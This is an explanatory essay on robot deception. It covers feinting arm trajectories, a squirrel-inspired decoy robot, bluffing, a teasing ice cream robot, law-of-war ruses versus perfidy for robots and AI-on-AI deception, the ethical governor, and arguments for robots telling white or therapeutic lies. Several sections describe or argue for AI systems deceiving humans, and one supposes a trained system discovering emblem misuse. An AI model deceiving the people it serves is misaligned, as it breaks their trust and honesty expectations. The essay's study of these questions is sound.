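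They also measured how a feint changes people's opinion of the robot, though with only 12 participants. Each person tried to work out which of two bottles a robot arm would take and to grab it first. The arm reached directly in two practice rounds and then feinted. After the feint, participants rated the robot as more adversarial and less trustworthy, and both changes were statistically significant. Seven people thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Of the other five, two attributed the movement to a programmer, and three thought the arm had to move that way, for example because it needed to stretch.

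Later experiments had similar results. According to the review by Esposito and colleagues, a 2021 study of 60 people by Ayub, Morales and Banerjee found that deceptive paths made a robot seem more intelligent and entertaining but less trustworthy. De Oliveira and colleagues studied 78 people the same year and found that such paths made a robot opponent seem more amusing and rational.

### Guarding an empty cache

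Arkin's laboratory based its feints on animal behavior. Tree squirrels patrol the places where they have hidden food, but biologists have seen them visit empty sites when a potential thief is near. In *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, Shim and Arkin programmed a robot to do the same. When it is alone, the robot visits its stores and waits longer at the fuller ones. When its camera detects a competitor, it starts visiting empty sites instead. The competitor wanders until it detects the squirrel robot. If the squirrel robot stays in one place long enough, the competitor treats that place as a store and goes to raid it.

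In simulation, the thief took an average of 10.4 minutes to find a real store when the robot made false visits and 7.69 minutes when it did not, over 30 runs of each. Shim and Arkin then used two physical robots, with two real stores and three empty sites. Without false visits, the thief found a store within three minutes in all five runs. With false visits, it found one within three minutes in two of five runs and within five minutes in all five.

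The trick only postpones a theft unless help is on the way. Arkin told IEEE Spectrum that a robot guarding ammunition or supplies might delay an enemy until reinforcements arrived. The robot also has to leave its real stores unguarded while it visits the empty ones.

The simulated thief was also easy to fool. In Shim and Arkin's design, it returns to wandering after a wasted trip and applies the same rule again. A thief with a memory could rule out each site it had found empty. A thief that knew the squirrel robot's habits could do better by assuming that any site the robot visited while being watched was empty and searching elsewhere. The squirrel robot has the same weakness as the exaggerated path. Occasional honest visits might help it for the same reason, but they could also lead the thief to a store.

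### Bluffing about strength

Arabian babblers, small desert birds, sometimes gather to harass a predator until it gives up. A weak bird that joins in is bluffing, because it would probably be caught if the predator attacked. Davis (2012) simulated such mobs in *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents* to see whether robots might gain from the same behaviour.

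The model is based on the handicap principle from biology, which holds that signals of strength stay honest when they burden the sender enough. The peacock's tail is a familiar example. Later theorists, including Alan Grafen, argued that a signalling system can still work with a limited amount of bluffing. If bluffs are rare, it still makes sense for a predator to take a show of strength seriously.

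In the simulations, as Arkin summarises them, bluffing was the best strategy when the bluffers brought the mob up to the smallest size that would make the predator flee. If that takes six birds, five strong birds and one weak one can drive the predator off without the weak one being found out. But if there are only three strong birds, a weak fourth does not change the predator's decision and only puts itself within reach. For these smaller mobs, complete honesty gave the lowest death rate as long as the penalty for bluffing was high. With a lower penalty, some bluffing could save lives even if the predator attacked.

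A bluff about strength therefore works only if it persuades the opponent not to attack. A robot would need to know how close the opponent is to backing down, which is hard to observe. The results come from simulation, and at the time Arkin was only beginning to implement the model on robots. He suggests that a threatened military robot might pretend to be able to fight. Its own side would have to know about the bluff, or a commander might send soldiers to rely on a robot that cannot protect them.

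### Pretending to be slow

A robot can also bluff by appearing less capable than it is. In *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?*, Terada and Ito (2011) had people play a Japanese children's game called Darumasan ga Koronda with a robot. One player chants with their back turned while the others creep closer, then turns round to catch anyone still moving. The robot first chanted and moved slowly so that players would think it unintelligent and unable to go faster, then suddenly sped up. According to Esposito and colleagues, the change made the 20 participants feel more outwitted and the robot's movement seem less predictable.

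Terada and Ito wanted people to feel deceived, because they took the feeling as evidence that people were treating the robot as something with intentions. In *HAI for Deceiving People* (2011), they reason that people normally understand a machine through the fixed rules it seems to follow. When it does something unexpected, people can conclude that it has broken down or that they had the rules wrong, or they can look for an intention behind it. They can feel tricked only if they look for an intention. This may be why Dragan's 12 participants disagreed, since a person who thinks the arm had to stretch has no reason to feel deceived.

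The bluff works only once with each opponent, since a robot that has shown its real speed can hardly pretend to be slow again. It also depends on the opponent judging the robot's abilities by its early behaviour. That mistake is mostly harmless in a children's game, but people decide how close to stand to real machines partly by how fast they have seen them move.

### A robot that won't hand over the ice cream

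Turkish ice cream sellers are known for repeatedly offering a customer a cone on a long rod and whisking it away before handing it over. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built an arm that does this with a mock cone on a 55-centimetre rod. Its five tricks include bouncing the cone from side to side, twisting it away from the approaching hand, and sweeping it off in a large arc just before the person can grasp it.

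The researchers recruited 91 people and lost one person's data to an equipment failure. Each participant received the cone once directly and once with the tricks, in random order. The researchers told them the study was about a robot handing over an object and did not mention deception. They also divided participants into three groups, which experienced short, medium or long tricks.

People rated the teasing robot much higher for pleasure and engagement, and slightly higher for competence. They rated it lower for reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethics, and they felt less safe. Handover type accounted for 45% of the variation in pleasure and 50% in perceived safety, after the analysis excluded other sources of variation. Researchers usually call anything above 14% a large effect. The length of the routine did not significantly affect ratings of the teasing robot.

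Perceived safety fell even though Kim and colleagues had taken care to make the robot safe. Magnets held the rod and cone in place so that they would come off in a collision, and several of the tricks moved the cone in arcs that kept it clear of the hand. People who got hold of the cone during the tricks felt no safer than people who didn't. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to the deceptive behaviour itself. But the teasing robot also moved faster, for longer and closer to people's hands than the direct one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being misled from the effect of these differences in movement. A robot that moved just as much but predictably would have made a better comparison.

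### When is a feint acceptable?

A robot plans a feint the same way whether the observer is a squash player, a thief or a nurse walking down a corridor. But these observers differ in whether they have agreed to be misled and in what they are relying on the robot's movement for.

A player's agreement to a game excuses a feint, as it does a bluff in poker. One participant in Dragan's study thought the robot's feint was deliberate but trusted it as much as before, because it had broken no rules. Others accepted that the robot had played by the rules but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them. Both reactions are reasonable, since agreeing to play a game doesn't oblige anyone to trust the robot afterwards.

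The ice cream study is a less clear case, because the participants had agreed to a handover and not to teasing. The tricks were at least short and obvious as they happened, and the routine ended with the robot offering the cone. Kim and colleagues cite the theory that people find a broken norm funny when it seems harmless, and most participants evidently enjoyed the routine. But enjoying the teasing is different from agreeing to it beforehand, and someone with a tremor or poor eyesight might find it humiliating. A stall could easily deal with this by advertising the routine and letting customers ask for a plain handover. Kim and colleagues would limit playful deception to settings such as entertainment, hospitality and shops, and think the loss of trust and perceived safety would probably be unacceptable in healthcare, industry and transport.

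Rivals have not agreed to be deceived. The thief watching the squirrel robot would prefer it to be honest, but he is studying its movements in order to rob it, and the robot doesn't owe him help with that. The same is true of the soldier in the overrun base, within the limits the law of war places on decoys and other tricks. This justification applies only when the rivalry is open. It would not cover a shop robot that led customers away from cheaper goods, because they would think the robot was guiding them when it was treating them as opponents.

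Rivalry is also usually limited to particular things. Two drivers who want the same parking space are rivals for the space, but each still relies on the other not to cause a crash. A driver may fairly hide an interest in the space until the last moment, but may not fairly pretend to turn left and then swing right across the other car.

This is harder for a robot that deceives by moving than for one that deceives in words. A robot can lie about a playing card and be truthful about everything else, but a feint towards the left-hand door misleads people about both the robot's goal and where its body will be in the next few seconds. Even a willing opponent needs to know where the robot's body will be to avoid getting hurt. A feint in a game is therefore acceptable only if a player who guesses wrong can lose nothing more than the point. Designers can ensure this with low speeds, light parts or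 a barrier.

A bystander has not agreed to a game or entered a contest. Someone crossing a hospital corridor sees a robot veer left and steps to the right, making the inference that Dragan's formula describes. If the veer was a feint, the robot has exploited the habit that keeps people out of its way. The bystander may not be the person the robot meant to mislead. The Wagner–Arkin test would not detect the problem, because its matrix includes only the robot and the mark.

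Dragan and colleagues suggest that a robot that can calculate how misleading a path is can also use their model to avoid misleading people by accident. It could work out what a bystander would infer from each planned movement and reject any path that made its real course seem unlikely. But Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that a person's viewpoint biases how they perceive a robot's motion. The robot would have to make the calculation separately for everyone in view, including people it may not have noticed. Until robots can do that reliably, the safer rule is that they should not feint where people who haven't agreed to it are walking.

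## Ruses, perfidy and command approval in military deception

The soldier searching the overrun base has not agreed to be misled, but the law of war mostly allows his enemy to deceive him. Armies may use ruses, such as lying about where they are, how strong they are and what they plan to do next. They may not commit perfidy, which means exploiting a lie about who has legal protection from attack, because soldiers who are fired on from behind a white flag soon stop respecting white flags. In *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin says his group's research is intended for military use, so these are the first rules its robots would have to obey.

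### What makes a deception perfidious

The central rule is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to believe that the law of armed conflict protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that confidence. The Protocol's examples are pretending to surrender or to negotiate under a flag of truce, pretending to be wounded, sick or a civilian, and using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state.

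Perfidy breaks Article 37 only if it leads to death, injury or capture. Price (2020) gives the example of a force that sends a few soldiers out under a flag of truce just to delay the enemy. This meets the Protocol's definition of perfidy, but because nobody is harmed, it breaks the rule on misusing flags of truce rather than Article 37.

A lie is perfidy only if it is the proximate cause of the harm, though the person deceived need not be the victim. Price takes an example from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. A unit emails the enemy that it will surrender at a certain place, then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept. This is perfidy even if none of those soldiers had heard of the email, because the email deceived whoever sent them.

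A ruse is a lawful deception of an enemy. Article 37 lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) adds dummy guns, fake radio traffic, false orders in the enemy commander's name and moved landmarks. A ruse may lead the enemy to act recklessly and may get him killed, but it must not break another rule of armed conflict or exploit his respect for legal protections. The robot's false trail in the base is plainly a ruse, since it misleads the soldier about a corridor without misleading him about the law.

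Price thinks that this narrow definition improved on the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid killing or wounding "treacherously" without defining treachery, so each side has to rely on its own sense of fair play. Sean Watts disagrees in *Law-of-War Perfidy*, arguing that states turned a commonly understood term for betraying trust into a technical one and lost much of the rule's purpose in doing so. The technical definition suits robots better in one respect, because nobody knows how to program a sense of fair play. But an engineer can also treat it as a specification and build a machine that deceives as much as the definition allows.

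States disagree about whether they may capture enemy personnel by inviting false confidence. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, cites both positions. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, says that such capture may be lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that customary law, which binds every state, forbids it. Unlike the Protocol, the statute of the International Criminal Court does not cover treacherous capture, although the Case Matrix Network notes that it does make treacherous killing and wounding crimes. If a state bound by the Protocol used a robot posing as a civilian vehicle to shut a patrol inside a warehouse, it would break Article 37 even if nobody was hurt. The United States might deny that any rule on perfidy applied to the same act.

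### Emblems, flags of truce and enemy uniforms

The rules on protected emblems, such as the red cross and the red crescent, are simpler and stricter. Price calls the ban on misusing them absolute, and the flag of truce falls under the same kind of ban. Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese add in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that a violation requires neither an intent to deceive nor a successful deception. This makes the ban much easier to apply to machines than Article 37, because it only has to be established that a robot showed an emblem it had no right to show, not what anyone believed or intended.

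It is less clear what counts as showing an emblem. States wrote these rules for emblems painted on vehicles or flown from poles. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether an email from a false Red Cross address would misuse the emblem, and Kwik and Wiese report similar doubts about domain names, IP addresses and metadata.

States also differ over when a force may use enemy uniforms and insignia. On the narrow view, a force may not use them while attacking. The U.S. Army's manual follows this view, forbidding them in combat and permitting them at other times. On the broader view, which Kwik and Wiese also describe, a force may not use them to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations either. Only the broader view would prohibit a drone from copying the enemy's identification signal to fly home through enemy air defences.

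### Five deceptive robots

The table shows how these rules apply to five robots. In it, "if someone suffers" means that the deception leads to a person's death, injury or capture.

| Deception | What the enemy is meant to think | Perfidy under Article 37? | Does it break the emblem or flag rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decoy with a false heat signature | A real weapon is there | No | No |
| A drone playing wrecked | The drone is out of action | No | No |
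| A robot feigning surrender | The people behind it have given up | Yes, if someone suffers | Yes, if it shows a white flag |
| An armed vehicle marked as an ambulance | It carries medics or patients | Yes, if someone suffers | Yes, even if nobody suffers |
| A signal that only software reads as "ambulance" | Perhaps nothing, if no human is watching | Disputed | Depends on the signal |

Decoys are the easy case, and Russia has used uncrewed ones on a large scale. Ukraine's air force counted 810 attack drones and decoys in one night in early September 2025. One common decoy is the Gerbera, a cheap foam and plywood aircraft that resembles the Shahed attack drone and leads defenders to waste missiles on it. Three nights later, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland, and Polish investigators identified Gerberas among the wreckage. The imitation was not perfidy, whatever else was unlawful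 about these attacks, because a Gerbera poses as a weapon and so invites the enemy to shoot. Decoys must now fool more sensors than they once did, and New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) argues that the spread of systems cued by military and commercial sensors has made deception harder.

A drone that drops to the ground and lies still is not feigning a legally protected status either. The law protects people whom wounds or sickness have put out of the fight, but a broken drone is still enemy equipment, and soldiers may destroy it. Someone who walks up to it takes a risk that the law does not require. It would be different if the wreck seemed to have a wounded crew inside and he went to help them.

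Surrender is a harder case, because a robot has no life for the enemy to spare. But soldiers could reasonably take a white flag on a robot as an offer by the people using it to surrender or talk. If the soldiers stop shooting and the robot fires on them, its operators have done with a robot what the unit in the Tallinn Manual did with an email. The case is less clear if the robot only lowers its gun and raises its arms, since a soldier might think he is still free to destroy it.

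A vehicle falsely marked as an ambulance breaks the emblem rule as soon as it sets out. If it then kills someone who held fire because of the red cross, the attack is also perfidy, even if the vehicle has no driver. But if it destroys only enemy robots, the perfidy rule in Article 37 does not apply, because a machine cannot be killed or injured in the sense the rule requires. As machines do more of the fighting, the emblem rule will more often be the only one of the two that applies.

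Price explains that soldiers may blend into a man-made background, such as a city, but may not feign civilian status and hide among civilians. The same distinction applies to robots disguised without an emblem. A grey robot against a grey wall is camouflaged, but an armed robot that looks like a courier's delivery robot and waits among real ones is posing as something the enemy must spare. If it kills from that disguise, its operators have committed perfidy.

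The last robot in the table exploits a weakness in machine vision. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, describes a turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed in 2017. Google's image classifier identified it as a rifle with about 90% certainty, even when the researchers turned it round. An attacker might alter a lorry in the same way, so that people still see a lorry but the enemy's software identifies it as an ambulance. If the lorry broadcasts a recognised medical code, the attacker has probably misused a protected signal. If it carries only a meaningless pattern, the attacker has misused no emblem, and only the rule on perfidy could apply, which requires that the attacker invited someone's confidence.

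### Can anyone betray a machine's confidence?

Price argues that only a human being can have the confidence that Article 37 protects. The rule is about killing, injuring and capturing an adversary, which happen to people. It also requires the adversary to believe something, and computers store and process information without believing it. The US law on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime support this argument, since both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

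In Price's test case, an enemy disguises malware as the manufacturer's software update and sends it to the pacemakers of American officials. The pacemakers malfunction when the war begins, and some of the officials die. Most of the Tallinn experts thought this would be perfidy. Price sides with the minority, who said that only a human can have the confidence that perfidy betrays. He also thinks it would be a mistake to extend the rule to deceiving computers. Almost all of cyberspace is civilian, so a military program that hides there will nearly always look civilian to other computers. If deceiving a computer in this way were enough, ordinary concealment could become perfidy whenever somebody died as a result.

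Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons. She discusses a case from the legal scholar William Boothby, in which an AI weapon holds fire when it detects a white flag and an enemy exploits this to attack personnel. A remote operator would have been deceived in the ordinary way. If nobody was watching, she very much doubts that current law would recognise any belief for the enemy to betray.

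Nine months later, Velenczei joined Samuel White and Kwik in arguing that current law covers such cases. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) begins with an uncrewed convoy that transmits humanitarian codes and moves like a medical evacuation. The enemy's surveillance software classifies it as medical, and a second system withholds fire. The convoy then releases armed drones that kill people. White, Kwik and Velenczei accept that the software believed nothing. They propose to read "confidence" functionally, so that a system relies on a signal of protection if the signal causes it to withhold an otherwise lawful attack.

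Their main argument is that the more faithfully an army programs its weapons to spare ambulances, the more it exposes itself to an enemy who imitates ambulances. If the law allowed that imitation, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore medical signals, which would endanger real patients. Machines also make the problem larger, because an army that finds a false signal that works can copy it to a whole fleet.

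The functional reading seems right for the convoy. A commander who sets a weapon to spare medical vehicles has decided to trust medical signals, and the attacker exploits that decision. Price accepts that the person deceived need not be the victim, and that the commander remains responsible for judging who is protected. It would therefore be odd if the rule did not cover the attacker just because the commander made the decision in advance. The weakness of this argument is that the commander trusted a kind of signal but never formed a belief about this particular convoy, and Article 37 may require more than that.

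The functional reading also need not have the consequences Price fears. White and colleagues limit it to someone who deliberately simulates a protected status so that the enemy's system will show the restraint the law requires, and who then exploits that restraint to harm people. When a pacemaker accepts a false update, its check of the software's source has failed, but it isn't sparing anyone from attack. So one can agree with Price about the pacemakers and still call the convoy perfidious. However, as long as the definitions of the crime refer to "persons", a state could be responsible for breaking Article 37 while a prosecutor struggled to convict anyone.

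White and colleagues would extend their reading to meaningless patterns if the attacker designed them to make the software detect something protected. A pattern that makes a tank look like a bush, by contrast, is camouflage. The attacker's intent is difficult to prove, because an engineer might have a computer search for any pattern that stops the enemy's weapons from firing, and the search might produce one that the software classifies as an ambulance, even though nobody chose that disguise.

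### When the robot chose the deception

Kwik and Wiese describe how software that defends a military network could learn to disguise it as the ICRC's. The designers train the software by trial and error to minimise successful attacks. Its data show that attackers tend to leave the ICRC's systems alone, and it can already set up decoys, so the disguise may be its best move. The scenario is hypothetical, but it resembles Floreano and colleagues' experiment, in which robots came to signal falsely because false signals scored well.

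Kwik and Wiese conclude that the operators' ignorance would be no defence under the emblem rule, which does not require intent. Perfidy does require intent, which White and colleagues look for in the people who design, deploy or direct the system. They set aside cases in which a machine discovers the trick without anyone foreseeing it. Their focus on people is sensible because a court can examine what a commander knew and intended, whereas an inquiry into a neural network's intent would mostly help the commander avoid that scrutiny.

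If a robot learns on its own that soldiers approach a machine showing a white flag, and shoots them when they do, its operators may not have committed perfidy the first time. Once they have read the log and sent the same robot out again, they are relying on that behavior, and the claim that nobody intended it is much weaker. It isn't settled whether such knowledge, or recklessness, is enough for perfidy, and White and colleagues leave the standard open. They also expect states to say that a deception was an accident of training. To test that claim, investigators would need access to the machine and to records of how it was built, and a state at war is unlikely to provide either.

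Kwik and Wiese suggest that designers address this beforehand by training the software further, under human supervision, not to use certain signs, domains and addresses, while leaving it free to invent other decoys. They warn that combining the two kinds of training is technically difficult.

### Who approves a deception

In the U.S. Army, a unit that proposes a tactical deception needs approval from two levels above it, so a battalion's plan would go past its brigade to the division. Local commanders use tactical deception to gain an advantage in their own fight. Larger deceptions, which support whole campaigns, follow a separate joint policy. In either case, the planners must write down what they want the enemy to do, which decision-maker they have to fool, what he should come to believe, and how the deception will end. Military lawyers review the plan. If the objective or anything else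 beyond a minor detail changes, the plan goes back to whoever approved it, but planners can usually adjust the timing and order of events themselves.

This procedure assumes that people plan the deception in advance, whereas a robot running the Wagner–Arkin test would decide for itself when and how to deceive. The closest equivalent would be for a commander to approve a range of deceptions beforehand, specifying the signals, enemy, area and period. The squirrel robot's false visits would fit such an approval easily, because the robot varies only when and where it makes them. A robot that came up with a new kind of deception would have changed the plan, and under the Army's rule it should have to ask for approval. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so no civilian regulator in Europe would step in if it failed to ask.

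Approval from above also helps to stop an army from fooling itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the doctrine for all the US armed services, tells commanders to identify and isolate the false information that their own deceptions produce. Otherwise, their staff may plan around it as fact. Neutral or friendly forces may also act on a false signal. A deception can also work too well. For example, a small force might use mostly decoys to pose as a large one and draw the enemy's defences away. If the enemy finds it threatening enough, he may attack, and the few soldiers there will face an assault meant for many more.

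Telling friendly forces about a deception would help protect them, but anyone who knows about it might reveal it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore restrict the full plan to a few people and make the planners responsible for knowing what everyone else is doing. The Joint Staff checks that deceptions in different regions don't conflict, and each plan must include a way to warn affected forces quickly if the enemy sees through the deception. Even if a robot that bluffs about its strength reports its true condition to its own commander, a neighbouring unit's sensors may detect the false display. Someone must be able to explain the display to that unit without revealing the deception more widely.

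Deception planners may not target or mislead the US Congress, the American public or the American news media, and the Army's manual adds the US government to this list. The ban covers both explicit and implicit attempts. It makes sense because a democracy's voters and legislators can't control an army that deceives them about what it does.

The ban is hard to keep because the Army's list of routes by which information reaches an enemy commander includes "foreign and domestic news media". A reporter who photographs decoy tanks may mislead American readers as well as the enemy. Under the manuals, lawyers review each deception to "eliminate, minimize, or mitigate" the chance of influencing a protected audience, wording which implies that some deceptions will still reach one. Foreign civilians have less protection. They are not on the list of forbidden audiences, although the Joint Chiefs require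 further legal review before planners deliberately target anyone outside the enemy's military decision-making.

### A software veto on unlawful force

Commanders approve a plan before it starts, but a robot may have only a fraction of a second to decide whether to fire. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe a program called an ethical governor that would check each such decision. It is named after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Whenever the robot is about to use lethal force, the governor can block the action or substitute a permissible one.

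The governor first turns data from the robot's sensors and its mission into simple statements, for example that the robot has properly identified the target or that the target is near a medical facility. It then compares these with two lists. One contains prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may fire. The other contains obligations from the rules of engagement. A typical prohibition reads:

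TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

One prohibition is true when the robot has identified a target but the target is too close to a protected building, and the governor then blocks the shot. The robot may fire only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. If those conditions are met, the governor searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to stop the target with the least harm to anyone else. If even the best option would do disproportionate harm, the robot holds fire. When a prohibition blocks a shot, the governor notifies the operator and lets the robot plan again.

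Arkin and colleagues built a prototype in a simulator, with funding from the Army Research Office. They assumed that the robot could identify its target, but conceded that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. The assumption matters here because perfidy works by making a target look like something else.

As designed, the governor would not detect perfidy by its own robot. Perfidy has two stages, a false signal and then an attack. The governor checks only lethal actions, so it would not check the signal. By the time the robot fires, the enemy soldier is a properly identified target standing in the open, and none of the listed prohibitions concerns why he is there. The governor also rebuilds its statements about the situation each time it checks an action, so it would need a separate record of the robot's earlier signals.

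A designer could easily repair some of this by making the governor check signals as well as shots, and by forbidding any armed robot to show a red cross, a white flag or a medical code. That would enforce most of the emblem rule. The designer could also forbid firing after any such signal until a commander had reviewed the situation. This second rule would be stricter than Article 37, since it would sometimes stop a lawful shot, but the governor would not have to work out what anyone intended or believed. The rule would have to cover the whole force, because one robot could show the flag while another fired.

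Some patterns look meaningless to people, but the enemy's recognition software classifies them as an ambulance. To detect such a pattern, the governor would need a copy of that software or a good imitation of it. The pattern's designers might have one, but they are the people the governor is supposed to restrain.

The governor is no better at recognising an enemy's perfidy, and an enemy can exploit its adherence to the rules. It would spare the false medical convoy, as its designers intended. In Arkin and colleagues' algorithm, when a known target appears to have surrendered, the robot holds fire and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. If the surrender is faked to set up an ambush, the notification sends those soldiers into it.

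Better authentication would help with some of these deceptions. The ICRC has developed a digital emblem with a certificate that Kwik and Wiese think software would be extremely unlikely to forge, and a NATO cyber defence centre has tested the emblem in an exercise. A weapon could check a medical convoy's certificate before sparing it, but this would endanger a real ambulance with a broken transmitter. Certificates would not help with feigned surrender, because soldiers who really surrender don't have them, and a robot that required one would shoot people who had given up.

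## Lies told for the benefit of the person deceived

The law of war permits ruses because the person deceived is an enemy. Some roboticists have proposed that robots should also deceive the people they help, for those people's own good. This is called other-oriented deception. People do this with placebos and surprise parties. One German nursing home has a fake bus stop outside, so that residents with Alzheimer's disease who try to go home will wait there and stay safe.

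### Eight types of robot deception

*A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (Shim and Arkin, 2013) classifies robot deception by who is deceived, who benefits, and whether the robot deceives through its body or its behaviour. Each has two possible values, which gives eight types.

| Who is deceived | Who benefits | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human | The robot | Body | A soft robot that changes colour to match its surroundings |
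| A human | The robot | Behaviour | Terada and Ito's robot, which pretended to be slow in a children's game |
| A human | The person deceived | Body | A hospital robot whose casing hides the needle from a frightened child |
| A human | The person deceived | Behaviour | A therapy machine that understates how hard a patient is pushing, so that the patient pushes harder |
| An animal or machine | The robot | Body | A drone that a radar mistakes for a bird |
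| An animal or machine | The robot | Behaviour | The squirrel robot that visits empty stores |
| An animal or machine | The one deceived | Body | A warm, furry robot that orphaned puppies take for their mother |
| An animal or machine | The one deceived | Behaviour | A robot sheepdog |

The needle, the drone and the puppies are invented illustrations, and the other five examples come from Shim and Arkin. Their sheepdog example fits poorly because they call its deception other-oriented for misleading the sheep to control the flock, but the shepherd probably gains more than the sheep do. The taxonomy has no category for deception that benefits a third party, which matters in human cases too. A care home that used soothing lies to manage with fewer staff could easily say the lies were for the residents' benefit.

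To make a robot deceive in this way, Shim and Arkin borrowed the ideas of motive, method and opportunity from criminology. The robot must find a situation in which deceiving someone would help them (motive), work out deceptive actions (method), and choose when to use one (opportunity). The method step is fairly mechanical. For example, if the honest gesture is to hold up three fingers, the robot can hold up two or none, and if the honest gesture is a happy one, it can substitute a neutral or sad one. In 2014 they had modelled only this step, leaving motive and opportunity for later work. Most of the ethical difficulty is in the motive, because the robot has to know what would be good for the person it deceives.

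### Why a social robot might need to lie

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell defended deceptive robots in a 2017 book chapter, *White Lies on Silver Tongues*, and discussed it that year in an interview with Gizmodo. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want robots that can work closely with them as guides, nurses and teammates.
2. A robot can do this well only if it takes part in conversation much as a person would.
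3. People often say misleading things for good social reasons.
4. Whether a misleading statement is wrong depends on the motive behind it, so some of these statements are acceptable.
5. Social robots therefore need to be able to deceive, and should sometimes do so.

For the third premise, Isaac's examples are praising a colleague's haircut and feigning interest in their favourite team. Bridewell adds the habit of telling a supervisor that a job will take three times as long as expected. This makes the employee look efficient but also protects the supervisor's plans from small delays.

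Proponents of robots that can lie also argue from emergencies. Suppose a murderer asks a robot where his intended victim is. A robot that cannot lie can at best stay silent, while one that can lie could send him the wrong way. Isaac points out that Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, might require the lie.

The second premise is the weakest. Isaac expects that robots that tell socially positive lies will seem more like us and so fit better into a team. But people work well with guide dogs, which don't tell white lies, and they might value a robot colleague because its praise is never just politeness. The murderer example doesn't depend on this premise, but it supports only an ability to lie in emergencies.

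Understanding deception is also different from practising it. Bridewell lists three capacities that a robot needs for either: it must be able to represent other people's beliefs and goals, the ordinary rules of conversation, and the motives that can override those rules. A robot could have all three without ever lying. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac explain how the same capacities would let a robot recognise when somebody is deceiving it.

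### Norms, motives and truth

Bridewell and Isaac call the ordinary rules of conversation "standing norms". They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers normally try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Other norms, such as politeness, can conflict with these. A robot could represent the norms as a ranked list of goals and look for the remark that satisfies as many as possible. Danaher repeats their example of a friend who asks what you thought of their poem. The reply "You must have put a lot of work into it" is evasive, but within what friends expect of a conversation.

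Deception begins when an ulterior motive, meaning a goal from outside the norms, takes priority over the norms. Suppose a used-car salesman says, "These wheels are in great condition." If he knows the wheels are poor, he is lying. If he doesn't know their condition, he is bullshitting, which means speaking without regard for the truth. If the wheels are fine but he wants to distract the customer from a failing engine, he is paltering, which means misleading with a true statement. If he doesn't know their condition but praises them to flatter a customer who chose them, he is pandering, which means bullshitting to please a particular audience.

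The customer can't tell these salesmen apart by checking the wheels. If the wheels are good, the salesman may be honest or paltering, and if they are bad, he may be lying or mistaken. The customer needs to know which, because a mistaken salesman can be corrected, while a palterer's other claims need checking. This is a good reason to classify deceptive speech by its motive.

Isaac and Bridewell also use the motive to decide whether a deception is acceptable, which creates a problem for their argument. Politeness is a standing norm, so a friend who tells a bad singer that he is the best, purely to be polite, has no ulterior motive and, on their strict theory, has not deceived him. In the interview, Isaac uses a broader sense, in which deception is any act intended to misdirect or to cause a false belief. The haircut and sports team examples count as deception only in this broader sense. Lying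 to the murderer counts in both, but it has little to do with fitting into a team. The argument therefore supports tactful robots, and perhaps robots that lie in rare emergencies, more than robots that deceive as part of ordinary social life.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a deception should be judged by its likely effects on individuals and society rather than by the deceiver's motive, since a well-meaning designer can still do harm. A motive test can also be too easy to pass. *Deception detection in educational AI*, a study of Japanese middle school students, treats deceit as desirable if its hidden goal is not malicious. A company could pass that test while having its robot tell lonely customers whatever keeps them subscribing, because it need not bear them any malice.

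A robot's motive still matters because it helps predict what the robot will do next. A robot that comforts a patient because comfort helps her should stop when comfort begins to harm her, but one that does so to keep her subscribed may well continue.

### The trapped woman and the missing mother

Suppose a rescue robot reaches a woman under a collapsed building. Her leg is badly injured, and if she panics she may bring down more rubble. She asks whether the leg is all right, and the robot tells her it is only a scratch. Human rescuers sometimes play down injuries in this way because they need the victim to stay calm and cooperate.

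In the second case, a man with advanced dementia asks a carer robot where his mother is. She died long ago, but the robot answers that she will come tomorrow. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) reports that human carers give answers like this, called therapeutic lies. In the early stages of dementia, carers usually try to keep people in touch with reality, for example by reminding them of the date. In the later stages, such reminders can cause distress, and some professional advice accepts lying.

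Arkin discusses both kinds of case in *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018), an article for *Technology and Society*. He takes Kant's ethics to mean that lying is fundamentally wrong, so Kant would condemn both. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could approve of either. Arkin also asks whether people have a fundamental right not to be deceived by robots. He suggests that even a rights-based approach might allow such lies because the intention is good.

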